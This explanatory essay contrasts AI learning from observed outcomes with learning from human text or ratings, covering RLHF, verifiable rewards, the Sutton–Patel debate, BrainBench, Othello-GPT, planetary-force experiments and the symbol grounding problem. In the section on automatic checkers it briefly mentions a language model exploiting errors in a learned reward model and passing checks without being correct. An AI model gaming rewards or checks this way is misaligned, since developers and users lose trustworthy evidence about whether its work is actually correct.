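# Grounding in AI systems: learning from what happens and learning from what people say happens

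## What makes learning grounded?

Learning is grounded when the error that corrects the learner comes from an observed outcome rather than from a person's statement or opinion. A backgammon program learns this way when it changes its play after losing, and so does a weather model when its developers correct it after forecast rain fails to arrive. This matters in AI because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their knowledge from what people have written about the world. Much of that text is right, and much of it comes from people's own trial and error, but learning from it doesn't test the model's own predictions against events.

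### The loop

Learning from outcomes is a closed loop with four steps. The system predicts something or takes an action. It then observes information about what happened, called the outcome signal. A calculation compares the prediction with the outcome and produces an error. The error then changes the system slightly before it makes its next prediction.

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It converts text to numbers, uses the weights to multiply and combine them, and outputs probabilities. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim "this program will run without crashing", and the program crashes. The training procedure works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the 0.9, then moves the weight a tiny distance in that direction. If the model is given the same claim again,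 it might answer 0.89. The correction is stored as small changes to the weights, not as the sentence "this program crashes". Because the model uses the same weights for every other claim, its answers about similar programs shift too. Training repeats this adjustment an enormous number of times.

### One claim, four corrections

Corrections to the claim about the program can come from at least four sources. Suppose the program is a short script that reads a list of customers from a file and prints an invoice for each. It works, except that it crashes when the file is empty.

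Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of existing text, such as a web page. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the standard form in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model assigns each token a probability given all the tokens before it, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Say someone posted the script on a forum with the comment "this runs without crashing". If the model gave the word "crashing" a probability of 0.2, its loss on that word is about 1.6. After training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss is about 0.2.

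All four steps of the loop are present here. The model predicts, observes, and changes in response to an error, but what it observes is the next word of a forum post. The person who wrote the post probably ran the script, so the comment is decent evidence. But the comment is wrong about empty files, and training on it makes the wrong sentence more likely, because the error measures distance from what the person wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that shares its title with the survey, shows what a model does when it has had only this training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and some notes about the calendar of 2009. The correct name and the rambling after it both appear because text like this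 tends to continue that way.

**A rater's opinion.** Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by giving each output or action it tries a number, called the reward, and making higher-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of which answers people prefer. Lambert describes how developers first train a model that can follow questions, then collect people's comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual fit assumes the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference *d* between their scores, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). If one answer scores 1 higher than another, the rater is predicted to prefer it about 73% of the time. Adding a hundred to every score would leave these predictions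 unchanged, so the scores only compare answers with each other, and no particular score means "true".

A rater might compare an answer that promises the script will run with one that warns about empty files. A careful programmer would pick the warning, but a rater in a hurry might prefer the confident answer. Liu and colleagues give a real example of how little of the rater's reasoning the data preserve. Asked who the South African president was, one model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, but the recorded label doesn't show whether they knew the fact or liked the cautious tone.

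**An automatic checker.** *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. For code, the function can run unit tests, which are small trials with known correct results. Because the script is run, a crash lowers the reward no matter how good the code looks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the main advantage of RLVR as the absence of a learned reward model, whose errors the language model could exploit. The guide also notes that an answer can pass the checks without being correct. For example, the invoice script passes if none of the test files is empty, even if it would fail on an empty one.

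The guide's list of checkable domains also includes factual questions whose answers a program looks up in a database. Unlike running code, a lookup compares the model's answer with something a person entered earlier. The check is automatic, but the database entry is no more an outcome than the forum post was. RLVR is therefore grounded to the extent that its checker makes something happen and reports the result.

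**Use by real customers.** Eventually a customer uploads an empty file and the script crashes, which is the event the original claim was about. This correction is also the slowest and messiest of the four. The fault may lie in the customer's own machine, many people never report a crash, and a report changes the model only if developers feed it back into training.

A record of many such runs also lets us check the 0.9 itself. A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the programs it gave a 70% chance do run. If only six hundred of a thousand programs given a 0.9 chance run, the 0.9 was too high, which a single crash could not show. But a well-calibrated model may still be no help in telling good scripts from bad ones. If 70% of all scripts run, a model that answers "70%" for every script is perfectly calibrated.

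### The working test

Learning is grounded when events can show that the model is wrong and the model changes as a result. The forum post doesn't meet the first condition, because only a person's words can contradict the model. The unreported crash does show that the model is wrong, but the model doesn't change.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, was working towards a test like this well before there were large language models. In a short note, Sutton (2000) called predictions grounded because their accuracy can be settled mechanically: start in the situation where the prediction was made, behave in the way it specifies until the outcome occurs, and compare. No person has to interpret anything. A later note by Sutton (2001) points out that contact with the world is not enough. A robot may use a camera to recognise doorways and may steer by them, and yet, if it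 fails to get through something it has labelled a doorway, the failure does nothing to its future labels unless people step in. His remedy is to attach a test to the knowledge. A robot that can try to sit down, and can measure whether it succeeded, can correct its own chair recogniser. (Sutton's wording in 2001 differs slightly from the sense used here. He called the robot's link to sensing and acting "grounded" and the missing piece a "verifier". The working test requires both.)

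His companion note from the following day, *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), generalizes this into the principle that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue checked its moves by searching ahead, but it scored positions with a function that people had tuned. It did not assess that function, so its engineers had to make any corrections after a loss. TD-Gammon, which played backgammon, assessed and improved its own scoring function.

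In practice, grounding is usually a matter of degree. One thing that varies is how directly the learner observes the outcome. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that anyone with the answer key can easily check a competition maths answer, while a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose and years to evaluate. Between these extremes, the learner observes a stand-in for the outcome, such as an exam mark in place of a knowledge of Spanish, or five test files in place of every file that customers will ever upload.

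It also matters whether the system chose the action. Choosing is not essential, since a weather forecaster only watches and tomorrow's rain can still prove it wrong. But a system that makes an intervention, meaning an action it selects itself, can look for cases that contradict its predictions, for example by trying the empty file. Sutton is stricter than the working test on this point. In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, he defines experience as the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world, and he excludes supervised learning because it depends on special training data. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) similarly gives low priority to special training sets and human assistance, on the grounds that such methods typically do not scale with computing power. Sutton told the podcaster Patel in *Richard Sutton* that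 language models learn from what a person did in a situation.

Another question is whether the change lasts. Suppose a coding assistant runs the invoice script, reads the crash message and repairs the code. It has adapted within that conversation, but its weights haven't changed, and unless something saves the lesson, the next conversation starts without it. Silver and Sutton (2025) say in a footnote to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that adaptation "may happen by any means", whether by updating weights or by adjusting in context to feedback. The agents they describe in the main text, however, carry what they have learned across months or years. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning", saying that all learning is continual and that the field is odd for needing the adjective.

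### Judging before and reporting after

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* is probably the best-known recent argument for grounded learning. In it, Sutton and David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, argue that AI is approaching the limit of what it can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science. They argue that further progress will come from data that agents generate by interacting with their environments.

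Silver and Sutton's central contrast is between two kinds of reward. In most training of language models, they write, an expert judges what the agent did without seeing the consequences, which they call human prejudgement. A grounded reward comes from the environment itself. For a health assistant, it might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor could use exam results, and a science agent working on global warming could use measurements of carbon dioxide. They prefer grounded rewards because an agent rewarded by human raters has no reason to adopt a strategy the raters underrate, however well it would have worked. Prejudgement therefore usually limits how well the agent can perform.

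People can give grounded feedback by reporting what happened. A user who says whether a cake was tasty is giving grounded feedback on the recipe, while an expert who grades the recipe before anyone has baked it is only predicting the result. The rater in the script example can give grounded feedback by running the script before choosing an answer. Such reports can still mislead, since a polite guest may praise a bad cake and the learner has only the guest's word for how it tasted.

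Silver and Sutton support the ceiling claim with a thought experiment. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They argue that moving past each way of thinking took experiments, so an agent without grounding would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. But it seems a learner can sometimes overturn a doctrine with records that someone else made. Kepler, for example, worked out the orbits of the planets largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had already recorded.

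The firmer evidence in the essay is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs created by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is good evidence that checked practice can take a system beyond imitation. But proof checking is fast and exact, and in his slides Sutton excludes mathematics from knowledge of the world because it is true in any world. For health, cooking and climate, the essay describes possible rewards but reports no agent trained on them. One of its proposed rewards comes from a materials simulator, which is a program that people wrote. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered simulations with precisely defined rewards but did not progress to open-ended problems.

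Someone also has to choose which signal to reward. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal and is adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction. They say this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, meaning agreement between what the agent pursues and what people want. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critical reply, objects that the essay treats the problem of making such agents obey or care about people as already solved in outline. This objection doesn't affect the claim about learning, because an agent could learn very effectively from a grounded reward that nobody should have given it.

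### Knowing as predicting

The essay builds on an older and bolder thesis. In a 2000 note, Sutton proposed that much if not most of our knowledge consists of predictions about what would happen if we behaved in a certain way, which he shortens in his slides to "to know is to predict experience". Such a prediction depends on the current situation, the assumed behavior, and the event that determines when to check the outcome. His example is knowing that if you go to the corner at noon, a bus will come within the hour. Representing this as a one-in-six chance for each ten-minute slot would leave out the useful part, that if no bus has come by 12:55, one is certain to come by 1:00. The prediction "When the clock reaches 1:00, a bus will have come" keeps that information, and anyone standing on the corner can check it.

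A lot of knowledge doesn't look like this. Sutton's slides set "The Eiffel tower is in Paris" and "Most birds have wings" beside "The 7th pixel will be blue in 3 steps", and he concedes that there is "quite a gap" between the two kinds. *Making Meaning* (2019) grants that learned predictions have had some success in supporting control and decisions, but doubts how far the categories a system builds from them amount to concepts of its environment. It cites reasoning about objects as an area where progress has stalled. Sutton replies that an agent gets information about the world only through its sensors, so every fact it knows must be a fact about its experience. This may well be right, but it doesn't explain how to build a concept like Paris from sensor data, which Sutton treats as an open research problem.

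The working test does not depend on the thesis. Someone who thinks that knowing where the Eiffel Tower is is nothing like a prediction can still ask whether a visit to Paris would correct a model that had the location wrong.

### "Grounding" as a product feature

Software companies also use "grounding" to mean searching for documents relevant to a question, adding them to the model's input and often citing them in the answer. This is useful, particularly for facts newer than the model's training data, but the search usually supplies more text. Asked about the invoice script, such a system might find the forum post, quote it accurately and link to it without running the script. The cited source may also fail to support the answer. An O'Reilly article says the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself on Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, and found errors that only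 he would have noticed, as well as cited sources that didn't support the text.

A retrieved document can record an outcome, as this morning's crash log would. Like the coding assistant reading its error message, a system that fetches the log has observed something that happened, but its weights don't change.

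## What does a model learn about the world from text alone?

Pretraining adjusts a language model to better predict what people wrote. People mostly write about things that happened, so the model is often a decent guide to the world. But where the writing gives a skewed picture of events, a model that predicts it perfectly has learned the same skewed picture.

### What the loss measures

For a text of *n* tokens, the pretraining loss is the average

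*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p*(…) is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. A model with the lowest possible loss has therefore learned how likely people are to write any given document.

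Suppose that after the words "The trial of the new drug", a share *q* of writers continue with "succeeded" and the rest with "failed". If a model gives "succeeded" a probability *p*, its average loss on that word is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The drug's real effect changes the best value of *p* only as far as it influenced what the writers wrote.

Now suppose that researchers run 1,000 drug trials and 500 succeed. Journals publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures.

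| | Trials run | Trials published |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 500 | 450 |
| Failed | 500 | 150 |
| Share that succeeded | 50% | 75% |

A model that learns from the published reports gets its lowest average loss, about 0.56, by giving success a probability of 75%. If it gave the true figure of 50%, its loss would be about 0.69, so training would push it toward 75%. More text of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. With ten times as many trials, journals would publish 4,500 successes and 1,500 failures, so the model would still learn 75%, only with a more precise estimate.

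This is a case of reporting bias, the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. People blink thousands of times a day and hardly ever mention it, while newspapers can cover a single murder for weeks. Popular mistakes have a similar effect. If most people who write about the Great Wall of China and the Moon claim that the wall is visible from the Moon, training makes a model more likely to repeat that claim, although much of the writing on this subject now corrects it.

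Besides published reports, text includes result tables, computer logs, lists of trials that researchers registered before starting, and articles about publication bias, all of which can help a reader correct for selective publication. Suppose a registry lists 1,000 trials, of which journals published 450 successes and 150 failures. A reader with both sources can tell that 400 results are missing and that the true success rate is between 45% (if every missing trial failed) and 85% (if every one succeeded). If another article reports that journals publish 90% of successes and 30% of failures, the reader can calculate that there were 450/0.9 = 500 successes and 150/0.3 = 500 failures, so the true success rate is 50%.

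Pretraining can even reward a model for making this correction. After the words "Counting the unpublished trials, the share that succeeded was", a well-informed writer would put 50%, so the loss favours that figure. A model could therefore learn both figures, and the wording of a question would affect which one it gives. But without a registry or a study of what journals reject, there is no record of how the published trials were selected. Almost any true success rate could then have produced the same 600 reports, and a model could not tell from the text which one did.

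### The argument between Sutton and Patel

Sutton thinks the difference between writing and events is much more fundamental than this. In their September 2025 interview, Patel suggested that emulating trillions of tokens of internet text would seem to require building a model of the world. Sutton disagreed, answering that a world model would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models can only predict what a person would say. In his view, people have a model of the world, and language models mimic people. In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel objected that Sutton was defining "world model" by the process Sutton considers necessary to build one, and ignoring the abilities the term implies. Patel's evidence that language models have those abilities is that he uses the models to learn about biology and history. This is weak evidence on its own,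 because he could also learn about these subjects from a good encyclopedia.

Sutton is right about the loss, as the drug trials show. But a lot of text records what happened after someone did something, and in such text his two kinds of prediction can coincide. Suppose a programmer writes "I ran the invoice script on an empty file and got", then pastes in the error message. To predict the pasted words, a model has to predict what the program printed. Zhu makes the point in general terms. If a text alternates between what someone observed and what they did, the same next-token loss trains a model on both. For a history *h*, an action *a* and the observation *o* that follows,

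*p*(*a*, *o* | *h*) = *p*(*a* | *h*) × *p*(*o* | *h*, *a*).

Sutton describes learning *p*(*a* | *h*) as imitation and says language models can't learn *p*(*o* | *h*, *a*), which means predicting the consequences of an action. Zhu warns that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over many steps. One difficulty is that the text may leave out people's reasons for acting as they do.

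Sutton also argues from goals. He told Patel that nothing in a language model's training defines the right thing to say, so there is no truth for its supposed knowledge to be about. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton said it can't be, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

This seems to be the weakest part of Sutton's case. He says in the same conversation that a system has ground truth if it predicts what will happen and then sees what happens. A weather forecaster does both without any influence over the rain. A language model isn't corrected by the events themselves, and giving it a goal wouldn't change that.

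The most practically important disagreement is about whether a text-trained model is a good place to start learning from outcomes. Patel thinks it is, because imitation lets a system get some answers right, and reinforcement learning needs some right answers to reinforce. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and each step has 10 options. A system that picks at random finds the proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice is never. If imitating human proofs raises the chance of each correct step to 80%, the system finds the whole proof about 1% of the time. Patel gives two examples, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and working applications written from scratch, and argues that reinforcement learning could not have achieved either without human data.

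Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, answered Sutton along the same lines. In remarks that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, he accepts that language models come from imitating people and their internet data, and says that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. But he doesn't think animals start from nothing either. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* summarises Karpathy's view that animals depend on an "evolutionary outer loop", meaning that evolution provides much of an animal's ability before it begins to learn. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they have a huge number of documents, so in a post that MarketNews republished, Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a way to avoid starting reinforcement learning from scratch.

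A starting point also doesn't have to be accurate. A model that first gives drug trials a 75% chance of success can still lower that estimate to 50% if it later learns from the results of all the trials.

One of Sutton's two answers is again that mathematics is a special case. He told Patel that working out the consequences of known rules resembles planning, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Working applications are a little harder to dismiss as a special case, though programs also follow exact rules.

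His other answer comes from "The Bitter Lesson", his 2019 essay on the history of AI, which argues that methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built around human knowledge. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge needn't be bad, but that it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this is because researchers get locked into it. Patel responded with the example of two Go programs, AlphaGo, which began with human games, and AlphaZero, which began with none. AlphaZero was the better player, but both were superhuman, so the human games evidently didn't stop AlphaGo from surpassing humans.

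By 2026 Sutton's public position had come fairly close to this. In Sequoia Capital's interview he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, positive because they let developers use enormous amounts of computing power, and negative because they will eventually be limited by what is on the internet. He also says that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends". The remaining dispute is largely about whether researchers who start with text will move on from it.

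Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how much of human learning is imitation, which affects how much knowledge people can pass on without each repeating the trials. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could reason out the whole procedure for finding a seal, making the bait and processing the meat safely, so each generation copies its elders and perhaps makes small changes. Sutton agreed with this account but called imitation a small addition to basic trial-and-error learning. That may be true of a squirrel, but his agreement is a larger concession when applied to a language model, because the text it reads contains the results of many trials, some of them fatal, that other people have already made.

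Sutton also argues that nothing surprises a language model in use, because it doesn't change when events contradict what it expected. Patel pointed out that a user can ask a model what someone is likely to say next and get a prediction, and that models working on a maths problem sometimes abandon one approach and try another. Sutton replied that answering a question about the future doesn't count as predicting it if the model stays the same when the answer turns out to be wrong. He is right that the weights don't change, and getting models to learn after release is a serious problem, but it is a different problem from what text can teach. A model that has stopped learning can retain what it learned from text, just as a retired doctor who has stopped reading the journals still knows a lot of medicine.

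### Predicting experiments nobody had reported

If language models could only repeat what people had already said, they should do badly at predicting the results of experiments that nobody had written up when their training data ended. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, using a benchmark called BrainBench. They took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 and had neuroscientists write a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a substantially different result. For example, an increase in brain activity might become a decrease. The task was to pick the real abstract from each pair.

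The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as a language model's choice. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss *L* given above. On 200 pairs, 15 models averaged 81.4% correct, where guessing would give 50%. The 171 neuroscientists who took the same test averaged 63.4%. When Luo and colleagues kept only the answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on that item, the human average rose to 66.2%.

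The models may have seen the abstracts before. To check, the researchers looked for text that is hard to compress but that a model finds very predictable, which suggests memorisation. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. Finally, the team trained a fairly small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items, and it also beat the human experts.

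Another worry is that an edited sentence may simply read less naturally than the original. But the models did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences with the altered results, so much of their advantage must have come from the background and methods. This is good evidence that reading can teach a model what new experiments are likely to find. People and models also found different items hard (the correlation in difficulty was only 0.15, against 0.75 between one model and another), so the models probably weren't just reproducing the judgement of a typical neuroscientist.

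BrainBench can't detect the mistake in the drug trial example, because its answer key consists of published abstracts. If three quarters of published trials succeed, a model that always predicts success will get 75% of them right without using any information about the drugs. Testing a model on every experiment in a registry, published or not, would better check whether it predicts what happens in experiments or what gets published.

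Luo and colleagues also describe the models as calibrated, but in a weaker sense than usual. They ranked each model's choices by the gap in perplexity between the two versions, and found that the models were right more often when the gap was larger. They couldn't compare stated probabilities with accuracy, because the models didn't output any.

### Does the model contain the board?

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to look inside it. Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white pieces on 64 squares. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, without showing it the board. They then applied a simple calculation, called a probe, to the network's internal numbers partway through a game to work out which pieces were on which squares. The probe's success became a standard example of a model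 of the world emerging from next-token prediction, and Zhu still cites it as one.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, question how much probes can show. A probe may extract several different descriptions of a game from the same numbers, but this doesn't show which description the network relies on. They therefore tested how a network learns something new. They trained several networks on 20 million games, then gave each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and trained each network further on 100 labelled examples. Different orders of play can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give them all the same label.

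The team repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored the networks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative guess. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had not been trained on any Othello games before the labelled examples scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on 20 million games therefore gave the network no advantage on this test, even though its predicted moves were almost always legal.

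Vafa and colleagues suggest an explanation. When they trained a network to draw the board, the drawing was often wrong, but the legal moves on it were frequently the same as those on the real board. The loss measures only how well the network predicts the next move, and a network can get this right with a partial picture of the board.

But the same paper contains evidence that the partial picture is useful. A transformer that had learned from Othello games correctly identified whether the board had more black or more white pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not. It had clearly learned a good deal about the board that it could apply to a new question, so it seems too simple to say that the network either has a world model or lacks one.

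### Kepler without Newton

Vafa and colleagues ran a better-known version of the test, using planets. In the seventeenth century, Kepler found that planets follow ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers many other things. Under this law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them, or *m*₁*m*₂/*r*².

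The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer to predict the next one. It did this almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In one sample of solar systems, the best formula was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. Other samples gave different nonsensical formulas. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

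The result is a strong objection to the idea that excellent prediction proves understanding. It is a weaker objection to learning from text, because the transformer was trained to predict where each simulated planet would go next, not on anything people had written. If this counts as a failure to learn about the world, systems that learn from events can fail in the same way.

A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traces the failure to design choices. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens rather than as an ordinary number, and at the start of training nothing marked token 3,500 as close to token 3,501. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network had only a blurred map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud of points. Newton's law of gravitation depends on the square of the distance,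 so a network that can't measure distance has little chance of discovering it.

Liu and colleagues gave their transformers plain numerical coordinates and added noise to the training examples, so that small errors would not build up. This produced a network that fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. To get from there to Newton, they restricted how far back the network could look. Under Newton's laws the next position depends only on the last two, approximately as

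**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − (*GM* **r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³)Δ*t*²,

where **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, *M* is the sun's mass and *G* is the gravitational constant. A network that can see hundreds of earlier positions can draw a curve through them and extend it. With only the most recent positions there is no long curve to extend, and the researchers found that the network came to represent the force instead.

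So next-step prediction can lead to Newton's law after all, at least with the right setup, but Liu and colleagues already knew the law when they chose the setup. This fits Sutton's remark to Patel that nothing in the standard training method makes a network generalise well, and that when one does, it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did. It isn't obvious how researchers would know what to adjust to get a network to learn a law that nobody has discovered yet.

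Vafa and colleagues also tested three chatbots whose training text must have covered Newton's law many times: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and a number labelled "outcome" for 10 of them. The chatbots had to predict the other 440 outcomes, and the prompt did not explain that these were forces.

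Someone who suspected gravity could have found the missing values with a calculator. In the sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.00002908, and multiplying the outcome by the squared distance gives 0.0212. Checking two other known values is enough to see the pattern. At (−26.04, −7.08), for instance, the product is again 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance then gives every missing value. Most of the chatbots' answers were still poor, and the formulas that best fit the answers were not Newton's. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three chatbots are now several releases old.

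## Do a text-trained model's words refer to the world?

A language model that gives new drugs a 75% chance of success when the real figure is 50% seems to be wrong about drugs. But its words can be wrong about drugs only if they are about drugs, and some philosophers and AI researchers think they aren't about anything until a person reads them.

Reference is separate from accuracy. Someone who thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is mistaken, but their belief is still about a real wall. A good dictionary is accurate and useful, but the word "apple" in it means something only to its readers.

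### Two arguments that text is not enough

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem: how could the symbols inside a machine mean anything without a person to interpret them? He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Applied to language models, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A dictionary explains each word using only other words.
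2. A reader who understands none of the words can look up one after another forever without reaching anything that a word stands for.
3. A system that has only text is in the same position as this reader.
4. So its words mean something only to people who have connected some words to things in another way.

In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad says that someone who had connected about 1,000 words directly to things could learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions, so people can talk about things they have never encountered. But the first 1,000 words can't also be learned from definitions. In his view, "apple" is directly grounded for a person who can recognise and handle apples.

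Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), tell a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen land, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Small talk goes well, until the islander is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Their argument is roughly:

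1. To know what an expression means is to know what people use it to communicate, which is usually about something other than language.
2. The octopus receives only the expressions.
3. Patterns among expressions don't reveal what people use them to communicate.
4. So the octopus can't learn what the messages mean, and neither can a model that learns only from text.

The bear attack in Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment slightly confuses the question of whether the octopus's words refer to bears with the question of whether its advice is good. A modern chatbot would probably give sensible advice, because plenty of people have written about bears. Bender and Koller can fairly reply that good advice doesn't prove that the chatbot's words are about bears, but by the same reasoning, the octopus's bad advice doesn't prove that its words aren't.

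### Five things called grounding

Part of the trouble is that researchers use "grounding" for several different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five:

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and stored sights, sounds or movements | "Football" and the movement of kicking |
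| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of the same words | Asking someone to repeat a garbled sentence |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of facts | MYCIN, an early medical program, checking symptoms against its rules |

Software companies that sell search as "grounding" offer the epistemic kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other kinds mostly connect one representation to another. Linking the word "dog" to a stored picture of a dog, for example, doesn't explain what makes the picture about dogs.

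Grounded learning is different from all five, which are accounts of what gives words their meaning or helps people share it.

### How text could connect a model to uranium

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a text-trained model's internal states can refer to things. They borrow two conditions from philosophical theories of how brains represent the world.

The first condition is that the state carries information about the thing because of a causal link, as smoke carries information about fire. Text meets this condition because people who live in the world wrote it. The order of words often follows the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" (I came, I saw, I conquered), so patterns in text can reveal something about its subject. A language model's link to a thing is indirect, but so are many of ours. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their words still refer to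 it. They rely on testimony passed along a chain of people, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see the model as one more link in that chain.

But a representation has to be capable of being wrong, and smoke can't misrepresent fire. The other condition is therefore a history of selection that gives the state a function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive. Similarly, some brain cells have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent when an optical illusion triggers them where there is no edge. This standard of correctness comes from the world and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about the cells.

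This condition is harder for a language model to meet. Pretraining directly scores the model on how well it predicts the next token, so a model that correctly predicts a false sentence has succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest two ways training might also select for tracking the world.

One way to connect a text-trained model's words to the world is further training on people's preferences. If judges reward the more accurate of two answers, training strengthens the internal states that help produce accurate answers, and the world determines which answers are accurate. These states can sometimes fail to track the facts and still have the function of tracking them, which is what matters for reference.

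They suggest more tentatively that predicting text can be enough by itself in some limited domains. People can report that a football match ended 2–1 in thousands of ways, and tracking the score takes less capacity than memorising every sentence. The evidence comes mainly from Othello-GPT, the network that learned from lists of moves. When Neel Nanda and colleagues edited its internal numbers to represent an opponent's piece as the player's own, its predicted moves changed to match. This is better evidence than a probe alone, although Vafa and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a network may track the board only partially.

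*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) puts less emphasis on RLHF than its preprint did. The preprint's abstract gave special prominence to models tuned with RLHF, while the published abstract doesn't mention RLHF and says that language models can meet both conditions. In a Brains Blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière still call fine-tuning their most straightforward argument, but it is now one way to meet a general condition.

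### Senses and a body

On this account, a model doesn't need a camera or a robot body to refer to things. More surprisingly, having them isn't enough either.

Imagine that developers record everything a thousand people see, hear, feel and do with their muscles for a year, and train a model to predict the next moment of each recording. The model has far more sensory data than any one person, but it never picks up a cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions wouldn't make its states refer to cups just because the data came from eyes and hands. Training would also have to strengthen some states because they track the cup. This could well happen, since knowing where the cup is helps to predict what the hand will feel next. But it's the same argument they make for text, and the fact that the data are sensory doesn't settle it. (The learning would be grounded in any case, because recorded events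 would correct the model.)

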